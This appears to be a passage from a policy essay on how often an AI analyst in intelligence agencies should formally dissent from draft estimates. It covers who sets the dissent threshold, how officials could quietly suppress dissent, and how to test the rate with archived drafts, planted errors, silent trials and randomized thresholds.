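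Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that, in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to shore up the view they already held. Their own experiment compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Charlan Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking.

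An AI that dissents to meet a quota is a devil's advocate, while one that dissents because its own estimate passed the threshold is closer to the sincere dissenter, at least in that it would otherwise have kept quiet. Readers who know about the quota can't tell which dissents the AI would have made without it, so the required ones could weaken the rest. An agency that wants artificial objections should label them, as Graham suggests, and keep them out of the formal dissent channel.

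One argument for frequent objections comes from Nemeth, who says that a majority draws much of its power from being unanimous and that a single challenger can free others to speak even when the challenger is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found some sign of this with AI in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior," gave the junior a different preference, and had an AI raise a counterargument after every eight messages. Juniors were more satisfied with the discussion with the AI than without it, and one was glad not to be the only person who stood out. But the groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time, and one senior reported more or less ignoring the AI because it was an AI.

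In another version, the junior could send a view privately and the AI would post it as its own. Juniors rated their psychological safety at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 when there was no AI, partly because they watched the group dismiss their opinions as a machine's. An analyst who is afraid of losing their job may be tempted to pass a dissent through the AI. The agency should not encourage this, because the objection would no longer carry its author's name or the weight that comes from someone taking a risk to make it.

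An AI can also be set to object only when a discussion seems to need it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision in which each member held some facts that the others lacked. After each message, a language model scored from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It stepped in only when the highest score exceeded 70. The score for devil's advocacy rose when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. All three members settled on the right candidate in 56.5 percent of groups with the AI, compared with 32.6 percent of groups without it.

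Córdova and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the objections from that of the summaries and prompts, or test thresholds other than 70. The AI didn't assess which candidate was best, so its threshold measured how hasty the group was, not how likely the group was to be wrong. An agency could use a similar trigger to prompt questions to drafters when every agency accepts a central judgment without argument. A hasty agreement may still be correct, so it shouldn't trigger a formal dissent on its own.

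The benefit may not be reliable either. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 281 groups, in which an AI facilitator got members to share more information but did not significantly change their decisions. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes that too many AI objections overload a group and strain its relationships, and that people then stop using the AI. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis, though it fits the evidence on alarm fatigue.

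Assigning one AI to oppose another looks even less promising. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had pairs of models debate opinion questions, and in some debates secretly told one model to oppose the other. The opposed models disagreed in 76 percent of their replies, up from 26 percent in ordinary debates, but changed their answers in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent. The questions had no correct answers, so keeping an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Qian recommends giving the models different information instead, because models with the same context rarely have anything new to tell each other.

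An agency also should not rely on another AI to decide which of several competing dissents to include under the cap. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites a test in which a model read a panel's whole debate and could overrule the majority. Only 42.7 percent of its reversals were right, and only a deliberately conservative system trained for the task could reverse decisions safely. In the paper's own experiments, one round of debate nearly eliminated disagreement among the AI judges, so an agency that uses a panel should record each model's view before the models see one another's.

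The best-known recent proposal for national security is *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), in which the retired Army officers Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell call for an AI "Chief Skeptic" that makes leaders compare rival hypotheses and replace vague assurances with probabilities. They write that it should know "how, when, and why to disagree," but they don't specify how often it should dissent, what threshold it should use or who should control that threshold. Their examples, which include the Challenger disaster and the Bay of Pigs invasion, are all failures that a skeptic might have prevented. They include no sound decisions that a skeptic might have delayed, so they provide no evidence about false alarms.

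### How an official could suppress dissent

Because the threshold is chosen, an official can also change it. An official who dislikes dissent could make a small adjustment to the rule that sounds reasonable and has nearly the same effect as a ban.

Suppose the official announces that the AI will dissent only when it is at least 60 percent sure, to avoid wasting the president's time on long shots. Of the six disagreements in the example, only those about the government's survival and the trade talks would remain, so the warning of an attack would be dropped. The remaining two are worth 12.9 of the original 90.9 units.

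Narrowing the definition of high stakes prevents dissent just as well. If "grave" comes to mean only a direct attack on American forces, A's attack on B drops to the serious class. Its threshold rises from 4 to 33 percent, so a 20 percent chance of war no longer qualifies for formal dissent. The published threshold for each class hasn't changed, so an outsider would have to read the definitions to notice.

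Flooding the channel is the hardest method to recognize, because it increases the number of dissents. The official tells the AI to dissent freely on minor points, in the name of openness. If *h* falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as a result, the value of the attack warning drops from 49.2 units to 12.4, and four of the other five dissents are no longer worth sending. A cap makes this even easier, since four trivial dissents in the first week of January would bar the AI from dissenting again until April.

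The firings and clearance revocations that Curlee described already give American analysts reason to think about such pressure. The Trump administration says it removed intelligence officials to end politicization that those officials were responsible for. A rule for AI dissent has to work whichever side is right. The AI should dissent from slanted judgments whether analysts are slanting them against the president or officials are pushing analysts to slant them in his favor.

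Who chooses the challengers matters as much as the threshold. In 1976, at the urging of a presidential advisory board, outside teams competed with the agencies' analysts on three questions about Soviet forces. The CIA's director and one of the board's committees chose the outsiders. The teams on air defense and missile accuracy worked constructively, but the team on Soviet objectives wrote a long attack on the analysts, which opponents of détente used after it leaked. In 2005 the commission that investigated the Iraq intelligence failure cited this episode when it asked for contrarian groups that would do more than take "a harder line." The AI equivalent would be choosing a model, or writing its instructions, so that it objects mostly in one direction.

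### Who should set the rule

The law makes officials report differences in judgment but gives no number, so any of several bodies could set one.

| Who sets the threshold | What they know best | How they might misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The office that writes the judgments | The evidence, and how hard objections are to check | Protecting its own work |
| An ombudsman | Complaints about bias across many papers | Deferring to whoever appoints the ombudsman |
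| The reader | What the reader's time is worth | Shutting out unwelcome news |
| A legislature | What the public needs officials to answer for | Partisan use, or rules that are slow to correct |

The producing office has the weakest claim to the final say over the threshold. Colby's staff noticed that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real effect on the analysis. An ombudsman is more independent, and the 2015 US directive on analytic standards already made one in the DNI's office responsible for complaints about politicization. But pressure on analysts may also come from the DNI's office, and the Dutch devil's advocate survived because senior leaders wanted to keep it.

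Several bodies can share control of the threshold. The reader can say how much time dissents may take, which sets *c*, but shouldn't choose which subjects they cover. Han and Martelaro's critic offers a model for this. It raised the four objections it judged most relevant before the designer could steer it toward some topics and away from others. The producing office can propose which judgments are grave, and the ombudsman can approve the definitions and hold the power to change the settings. Congress can require the agencies to have a written rule and to report every change to the intelligence committees. An official who wanted to mute the AI would then need help from at least one other body or have to do it on the record.

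Three safeguards would make this harder to evade. First, the agency should publish the rule to its analysts and readers before the AI uses it. Claver found that openness about criteria makes colleagues less defensive, and publication would also let them notice when an expected dissent is missing. Second, the agency should log every change to the threshold, the definitions, the model and its instructions, recording who made it and why. Each change should apply only to papers begun afterward, so that nobody can raise the threshold to block a dissent already in progress. Third, before approving a change, the ombudsman should apply the new rule to the previous year's disagreements and list the dissents it would have removed. An official would find it much harder to defend a threshold of "at least 60 percent" if that list included a warning of war.

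The rule also has to set the same threshold for errors with the same consequences, whichever policy they favor. If only a missed attack counts as grave, a dissent that a threat is greater than the agencies think needs a probability of 4 percent, but a dissent that it is smaller needs 33 percent. An AI that doubted Iraq's nuclear program in 2002 would then have faced the higher threshold, although overstating a threat can also lead to war. The number of dissents in each direction can still differ, because if the agencies tend to err on one side, most justified dissents will come from the other. The ombudsman can check the thresholds by reversing the direction of a sample of disagreements, keeping the probability and consequences the same, and seeing whether the AI still dissents.

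## Testing whether the dissent rate is right

After an agency chooses a threshold for dissent, it still has to find out whether the threshold works. Counting dissents isn't enough, because a good threshold and a bad one can produce the same count. Suppose an AI dissents from 12 of 1,000 judgments. If the 1,000 contained 12 serious errors and the AI found ten, the threshold is about right. If they contained 50 and the AI found two, readers spent time on ten false alarms while 48 errors went uncontested.

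### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what managers need to know, but each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What the agency records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of dissents justified | Dissents that told readers nothing new |
| Hit rate | Share of serious errors contested | Any number of false alarms |
| Uptake | Share of dissents answered on the merits | Careful answers to worthless dissents |
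| Reading time | Minutes that readers and their staff spend on each dissent | Whether a quick reader understood the dissent or skipped it |
| Justified changes | Judgments that people changed because of a dissent, split into changes that proved right and wrong | Whether the changes mattered to anyone's decision |

A hospital case in *Tempo* (2025) shows why high precision isn't enough. A tool for detecting severe sepsis mostly flagged patients staff were already monitoring or treating, so clinicians largely saw its alerts as redundant. The developers then built a version that predicted sepsis before it set in. Clinicians liked it less and changed treatment less often, perhaps because the patients still looked stable and nobody had agreed what to do after an alert. A dissent can fail in the same two ways, by telling officials what they already know or by warning them of something they can't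 act on.

Averages can also hide readers who have given up. At Penda, the Kenyan clinic network, managers tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. It fell from 20 percent to zero among the clinicians who responded best, but rose again toward the end among those who responded worst. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians might have missed such an alert, left it unread or deliberately rejected it, and each calls for a different response. Managers of an AI channel should therefore look at uptake reader by reader.

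### Judging the reasoning separately from the outcome

A dissent can be justified even if the majority turns out to be right. Suppose the AI shows that the only source for an expected missile test is a fabricator, and the test happens anyway. The agencies were right by luck, and the reader was better off knowing how weak the agencies' evidence was. The AI can also be right by luck. An agency should therefore give each dissent two scores, one for its reasoning and one for the outcome, and report precision on both.

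People who know the outcome tend to rate the reasoning of the side that was right more highly, so reviewers should judge the reasoning before the outcome is known and without seeing who wrote it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament in which people rated the usefulness of other forecasters' explanations on a five-point scale without seeing the probabilities. The raters had already forecast the same questions, so they knew the subject.

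One reviewer isn't enough. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (*Better Together*, 2019) had 15 people rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on the official US standards for analysis. A single rater's reliability was 0.37, which counts as poor on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging six raised it to 0.77. Dropping one criterion, on the use of visual information, raised the three-rater figure to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. An agency might therefore do well to use three reviewers and a short list of criteria. The raters in this experiment were humanities graduates, and Marcoci and colleagues expect real intelligence problems to be harder.

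Reviewers can also agree with one another and still be wrong about what good reasoning is. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the profession's standards grew out of the views of prominent insiders, with little testing of whether the standards improve accuracy. If reviewers approve 80 percent of an AI's dissents but only 20 percent prove correct over many cases, managers should suspect that the AI writes persuasively and the reviewers share its blind spots.

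### Why estimates are hard to score

Abbot Smith tried to calculate a "batting average" for national estimates and found it impossible. The obstacles he described apply equally to dissents.

Most judgments were too easy. Smith compared a score based on all of them to a major league team's average against a weak team. An AI that agreed with thousands of safe judgments would also look excellent. The agency should score the judgments that matter, but people disagree about which those are, so someone has to choose them before the outcomes are known.

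Many judgments have no outcome to check. Analysts might estimate how other countries would respond to an action the United States never takes. Or they might write that a foreign leader is in serious trouble, but then nothing happens and nobody learns whether the trouble was real. In these cases, an agency can score only the reasoning.

Some estimates turn out partly right. If an estimate gives the Soviets 500 missiles and they have 510, the error is probably negligible, but Smith could not say how many more would make the estimate wrong. In March 1953 the agencies judged that the Soviets could test a thermonuclear device by mid-1955. On August 18, six days after the Soviets had tested one, the agencies wrote that a test might come at any time. Smith thought this record could be seen as good or bad.

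In their study of Canadian forecasts, Mandel and Barnes counted an ambiguous outcome as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 of an occurrence, depending on which way the evidence leaned. Including these cases worsened the analysts' average error score only from 0.074 to 0.090, so the study's conclusions didn't depend on leaving them out. But a large share of forecasts may remain unusable. In their 2017 study, they could code only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts they extracted from intelligence reports.

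An agency can reduce the ambiguity by writing a scoring rule when the AI files its dissent. For example, reviewers might score the AI as right if the country has more than 600 missiles by December, wrong if it has fewer than 550, and half right in between. Such a rule won't capture everything a paper conveys. Smith believed that a paper could be basically correct even if many of its statements were wrong, because readers also take a message from its tone and emphasis. Reviewers could therefore also write down, before the outcome, what they think the whole paper leads readers to expect.

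A dissent that readers heed may also change the outcome. Smith noted that an American policy adopted because of an estimate might prevent the event the estimate forecast. Suppose an AI files ten dissents, each correctly warning of a coup, and officials act on three of them and stop those plots. Scoring by outcomes would count seven justified dissents and three false alarms, which lowers the AI's precision from 100 to 70 percent. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) addresses the same problem in medicine by requiring evaluators either to show that the model didn't influence care or to keep a comparison group that never saw its signals.

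### Archived estimates

The quickest test is to give the AI old drafts, with only the reports available at the time, and see which judgments it disputes. An agency can run thousands of these tests in a few days, and it already knows many of the outcomes. Unfortunately, the AI may have learned those outcomes in training. Its training data won't include a classified estimate, but it probably will include news coverage and histories of what happened next.

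Testers usually look for this leakage by comparing a model's forecasts of events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four still did better on the questions that resolved earlier, which is the pattern testers take for leakage. This pattern can appear without leakage because a model's knowledge goes stale after its cutoff.

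Zhang and Stadie treat leakage as a pull toward the truth. If *f* is the forecast that the model would honestly make, *y* is the outcome (1 or 0) and *w* is the strength of the leak, the model's forecast becomes

(1 − *w*)*f* + *wy*.

If a model absorbs a fraction *w* of the leaked signal, its squared error shrinks to (1 − *w*)² of what it would be without the leak. A model that absorbs half of the signal therefore gets 75 percent of the benefit of knowing the answer, and one that absorbs 30 percent gets 51 percent.

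Small leaks can also change decisions about dissent. Suppose that, without a leak, an AI would put the dissent probability at 20 percent for a judgment that turned out wrong. With a threshold of 33 percent, it would stay silent. A leak of *w* = 0.3 raises the probability to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44 percent, so the AI dissents and appears to have caught the error. Managers who tuned the threshold on such cases would set it too high, because the AI would give errors much lower probabilities in live work.

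Leakage is worst for outcomes that surprised people and then received wide coverage, such as the Cuban missiles, the 1973 war and the Iraq weapons estimate. These are the cases an agency would most like to use.

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. The first is to look for a sudden jump in a model's error at its training cutoff. Memorized outcomes stop there, while the model's other knowledge should change gradually over time, so a jump indicates leakage. The second is to compare the model with an older, related model whose training ended before any of the events. Any change in accuracy over time that the older model doesn't share is counted as leakage, though this overstates the leakage if the older model is much weaker. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the usual check would have flagged, so an archive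 test can be worth running.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into separate claims and checks whether each rests on information from after the forecast date. This would expose an AI that disputed the 2002 Iraq estimate by citing what inspectors found in 2004, but it could miss a leak that shifts the probability without appearing in the explanation. The safest archive is intelligence papers written after the model's training cutoff, though few of their longer-term judgments can be checked yet.

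### Drafts with planted errors

Planting errors in drafts avoids the leakage problem because the model can't have read about them, and the testers know what is wrong. The best examples come from tests of AI reviewers of scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, made four copies of each of 30 recent papers. They left one copy clean and put up to four errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in each of the others, 357 in total. They used the altered copies to measure the detection rate and the clean ones to check for false alarms.

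The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. Newer models have replaced both, but an agency should expect large differences between models even with the same instructions and threshold.

How many planted errors a model catches also depends on the kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models had caught nearly all of an easier first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important text. The best system caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports a smaller test in which a model caught nine of 12 absurd insertions but only six of 12 statements whose meaning the testers had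 plausibly reversed.

The hit rate in such a test therefore depends on the mix of inserted mistakes and omissions. If an AI catches 80 percent of inserted mistakes and 30 percent of omissions, it scores 70 percent on a set with one omission in five and 40 percent on a set with four in five. An agency should report the two figures separately. To create omissions, it could use the method in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which removed the assumptions behind a judgment from security analysts' reports and blurred the links in their reasoning. In an intelligence draft, the agency might delete the sentence that says a source has lied before.

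Because real bombs and guns are rare, many airports test screeners during live work by projecting stored images of these weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and many countries require this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) warns that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. An intelligence agency should plant errors only in copies of its reports, since a planted error that went unnoticed in a real report could mislead a president.

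The nearest American intelligence program is IARPA's *REASON*. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, wanted AI that would comment on the reasoning in analysts' draft reports and suggest evidence, and an independent team to test it. According to GovConWire's *iarpa army issue baa on intelligence analysis report program*, each test cycle was to have about 20 problems, each with a draft and a question. The program was meant to help drafters, so its tests would be more useful for judging private comments than formal dissent. IARPA's description gives no results.

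Testers can plant only the errors they think of, and better test design won't remove that limit. They would not have thought to plant the 1958 assumption about Soviet relations with China, for example.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the AI reads real drafts as they come in and records its disagreements without showing them to drafters or readers. The agency fixes the model, its instructions and the threshold for dissent beforehand. Nobody can act on the dissents, so they can't change the outcomes. The method is well established in medicine, where a review cited in *STEP* (2026) found 75 silent evaluations of AI in 16 countries.

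*The silent trial* describes a model that did much worse on live cases than on old ones. The model was built to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. On old cases, given one infant with an obstruction and one without, it ranked the pair correctly about 90 percent of the time. On live cases the figure was 50 percent, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the figure rose to between 85 and 91 percent in two further silent trials.

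An AI analyst could have trouble with similar changes. For example, it might have learned from finished estimates and then have to read half-written drafts with missing source notes. A silent trial would also show how many dissents to expect each month and whether they arrive before coordination ends.

The trial has to be long, perhaps a year or two, because an agency may wait months to learn whether a judgment was right. Hospitals usually learn within days whether a patient got worse, yet their silent evaluations of warning systems lasted 4.4 months on average, and none took more than ten, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*. The agency should concentrate on judgments that events will settle within months.

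Withholding the AI's dissents could also be dangerous. If the AI finds strong evidence of a coming attack, the agency can't leave it in a log for the sake of the experiment. One officer outside the drafting team should read the most serious disagreements and have the power to disclose them. The agency can still review the reasoning in the disclosed cases, but it should analyze their outcomes separately.

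### Assigning thresholds at random

A silent trial can't measure uptake or show whether dissents improve decisions. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) argues that accuracy scores don't show how much harm a hospital's alerts will prevent, and describes a trial design that would. Researchers activate the alerts for one group, suppress them for the other, and count the alerts in both groups as workload.

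Penda's study worked this way. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, or that it existed. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4 percent fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily have been chance. After managers began following up the alerts, the reduction was 13 percent. If Penda had ended the study after a month, it might have abandoned a useful tool.

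To compare thresholds, an agency could take 90 short papers on political stability and randomly assign each a threshold of 20, 33 or 50 percent, with 30 papers at each. The AI would record every disagreement but show readers only those above the assigned threshold. Researchers would then compare how long readers took and what they did, such as asking for more evidence, changing a plan or leaving it alone.

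This would show the effect of particular dissents but probably not alarm fatigue, because a reader who gets papers from all three groups carries the annoyance from one to the next. To measure fatigue, the agency has to keep each reader or office on one threshold for months, as Penda did by assigning clinicians rather than patients. There are few senior officials and only one president, so much of this work would have to use their staff, or former officials reading disguised versions of past cases.

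Testing should also check whether a high threshold for dissent causes harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, with all of an AI's predictions, and with some predictions withheld, including every wrong one. Withholding predictions reduced the damage from bad advice overall but led clinicians to miss more cases. Perhaps some clinicians took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, and readers might interpret an AI analyst's lack of dissent the same way.

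If randomization isn't practical, *DEPLOYR* (2023) suggests comparing cases just above and just below a threshold. With a threshold of 33 percent, judgments with dissent probabilities of 32 and 34 percent are nearly alike, but readers see a dissent only on the second. Any sharp difference in what they do next is probably the dissent's effect. The comparison is of little use for judging dissents at 80 percent, but it directly helps decide whether to raise or lower the threshold slightly.

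### How many cases it takes

Suppose that after a year, reviewers find that 6 of an AI's 10 dissents were justified. Its precision seems to be 60 percent, but the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent. If its true precision were 26 percent, it would get six or more out of ten right only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 88 percent, it would get six or fewer right equally rarely. If dissents need to be right 33 percent of the time to be worth making, as serious ones did in the earlier example, this AI's dissents could be very useful or could do more harm than good.

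With 60 justified dissents out of 100, the interval narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. At ten dissents a year, collecting 100 takes a decade, and the agency will have replaced the model many times by then. By the usual standards, distinguishing a threshold with 61 percent precision from one with 30 percent requires about 40 scored dissents at each threshold, and distinguishing 61 percent from 50 percent requires about 320 at each.

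These figures assume that the dissents are independent. Six dissents about one crisis may all depend on whether a single general is loyal, in which case the agency learns little more from all six than it would from one.

### Scoring disagreements below the threshold

Formal dissents are only a small share of the judgments on which an agency can test an AI. If the AI also records every disagreement that fell short of the threshold for formal dissent, the agency has many more cases to test and can see which of them should have been formal dissents.

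The stricter AI from the earlier example dissented from 49 of 1,000 judgments and was justified in 30. Suppose it also had 101 disagreements below the threshold. Reviewers score all of them and find that ten concerned serious errors. The AI agreed with the remaining 850 judgments, so reviewers score a random fifth of those, or 170, and find two serious errors, which suggests about ten among all 850. The AI has therefore missed about 20 serious errors and caught 30, a hit rate of about 60 percent.

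A lower threshold might have caught the ten errors just below the current one. It wouldn't help with the ten that the AI agreed with, which call for a better model or better information. The estimate is rough, because the sample could easily have contained one error or four instead of two, and the hit rate would then have been 67 or 50 percent.

If reviewers score a sample of 100 uncontested judgments and find them all sound, as many as 3 percent of all uncontested judgments could still be seriously wrong. The looser AI left errors in 1.2 percent of the judgments it didn't contest, and the stricter AI in 2.1 percent, so reviewers couldn't tell the two apart with a sample of 100.

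Managers can also use disagreements below the threshold to check whether the AI's probabilities are accurate in the range where they might set the threshold. If the AI gave each of 60 disagreements about a 25 percent chance of being justified and 30 prove justified, it is too cautious, and managers should correct its probabilities before changing the threshold.

*To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, used both real and planted errors to save work. It had people check what an AI had flagged in 60 real papers to estimate the AI's precision, and it planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to estimate the hit rate. An agency could do the same each year and use its sample of uncontested judgments to check whether the planted errors resemble real ones.

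### Warning signs

Between full tests, managers can watch for changes that suggest the rate has gone wrong.

| Warning sign | What to check | Likely adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake falls while precision holds steady | Repetition, reading time, and whether readers already knew | Merge or shorten dissents, and drop those of least value |
| The rate shifts after a model update | Old and new models on the same drafts | Correct the probabilities, reset the threshold or restore the old model |
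| All dissents favor one policy direction | Misses and weaker disagreements in the other direction | Correct the instructions or model if the misses are lopsided |
| A serious error follows a long silence | The AI's record for that judgment | Depends on whether the AI read, doubted or accepted the judgment |

When uptake falls but precision doesn't, retraining the AI to be more accurate is unlikely to help. Readers may be getting too many dissents or the same one repeatedly. If the dissents are new and useful, a reader's new assistant may not be passing them on.

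A model update can change the dissent rate without the agency knowing. Litvak notes that providers replace some models under an unchanged name, and that two commercial review tools gave no version number. The agency should insist on a fixed version and keep the previous one available after an update. Suppose the dissent rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent after an update. If the new model finds more planted errors and raises no more false alarms on clean drafts, it is an improvement, and managers only need to decide whether readers have time for the extra dissents. If only the false alarms increase, managers should go back to the old model. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends that hospitals write such procedures before they deploy a system.

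One-sided dissents are harder to interpret. If each dissent were equally likely to point in either direction, eight out of eight would point the same way less than 1 percent of the time. But the agencies may be erring in one direction, or all eight dissents may rest on one premise. Forcing the AI to balance its dissents would add false alarms on one side and suppress good objections on the other. Managers should change the AI only if it also misses more errors in the neglected direction or fails the ombudsman's test with reversed cases.

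A single missed error is weak evidence against the AI, even if the error is serious, follows a long silence and makes people want to lower the threshold at once. An AI with a hit rate of 60 percent misses two errors in five, though it would miss three in a row only about 6 percent of the time. The reviewers in Joshi and colleagues' health-monitoring group couldn't tell a calm day from a badly set threshold, but an agency with a complete log can look up what happened. If the AI never received the draft, the fault is in how drafts are delivered. If it put the dissent probability at 30 percent and the threshold was 33 percent, managers should check how many other disagreements in that range proved justified, and lower the threshold if many did. If it put the probability at 2 percent, no usable threshold would have caught the error, and managers should find out what evidence the AI lacked or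 misread.
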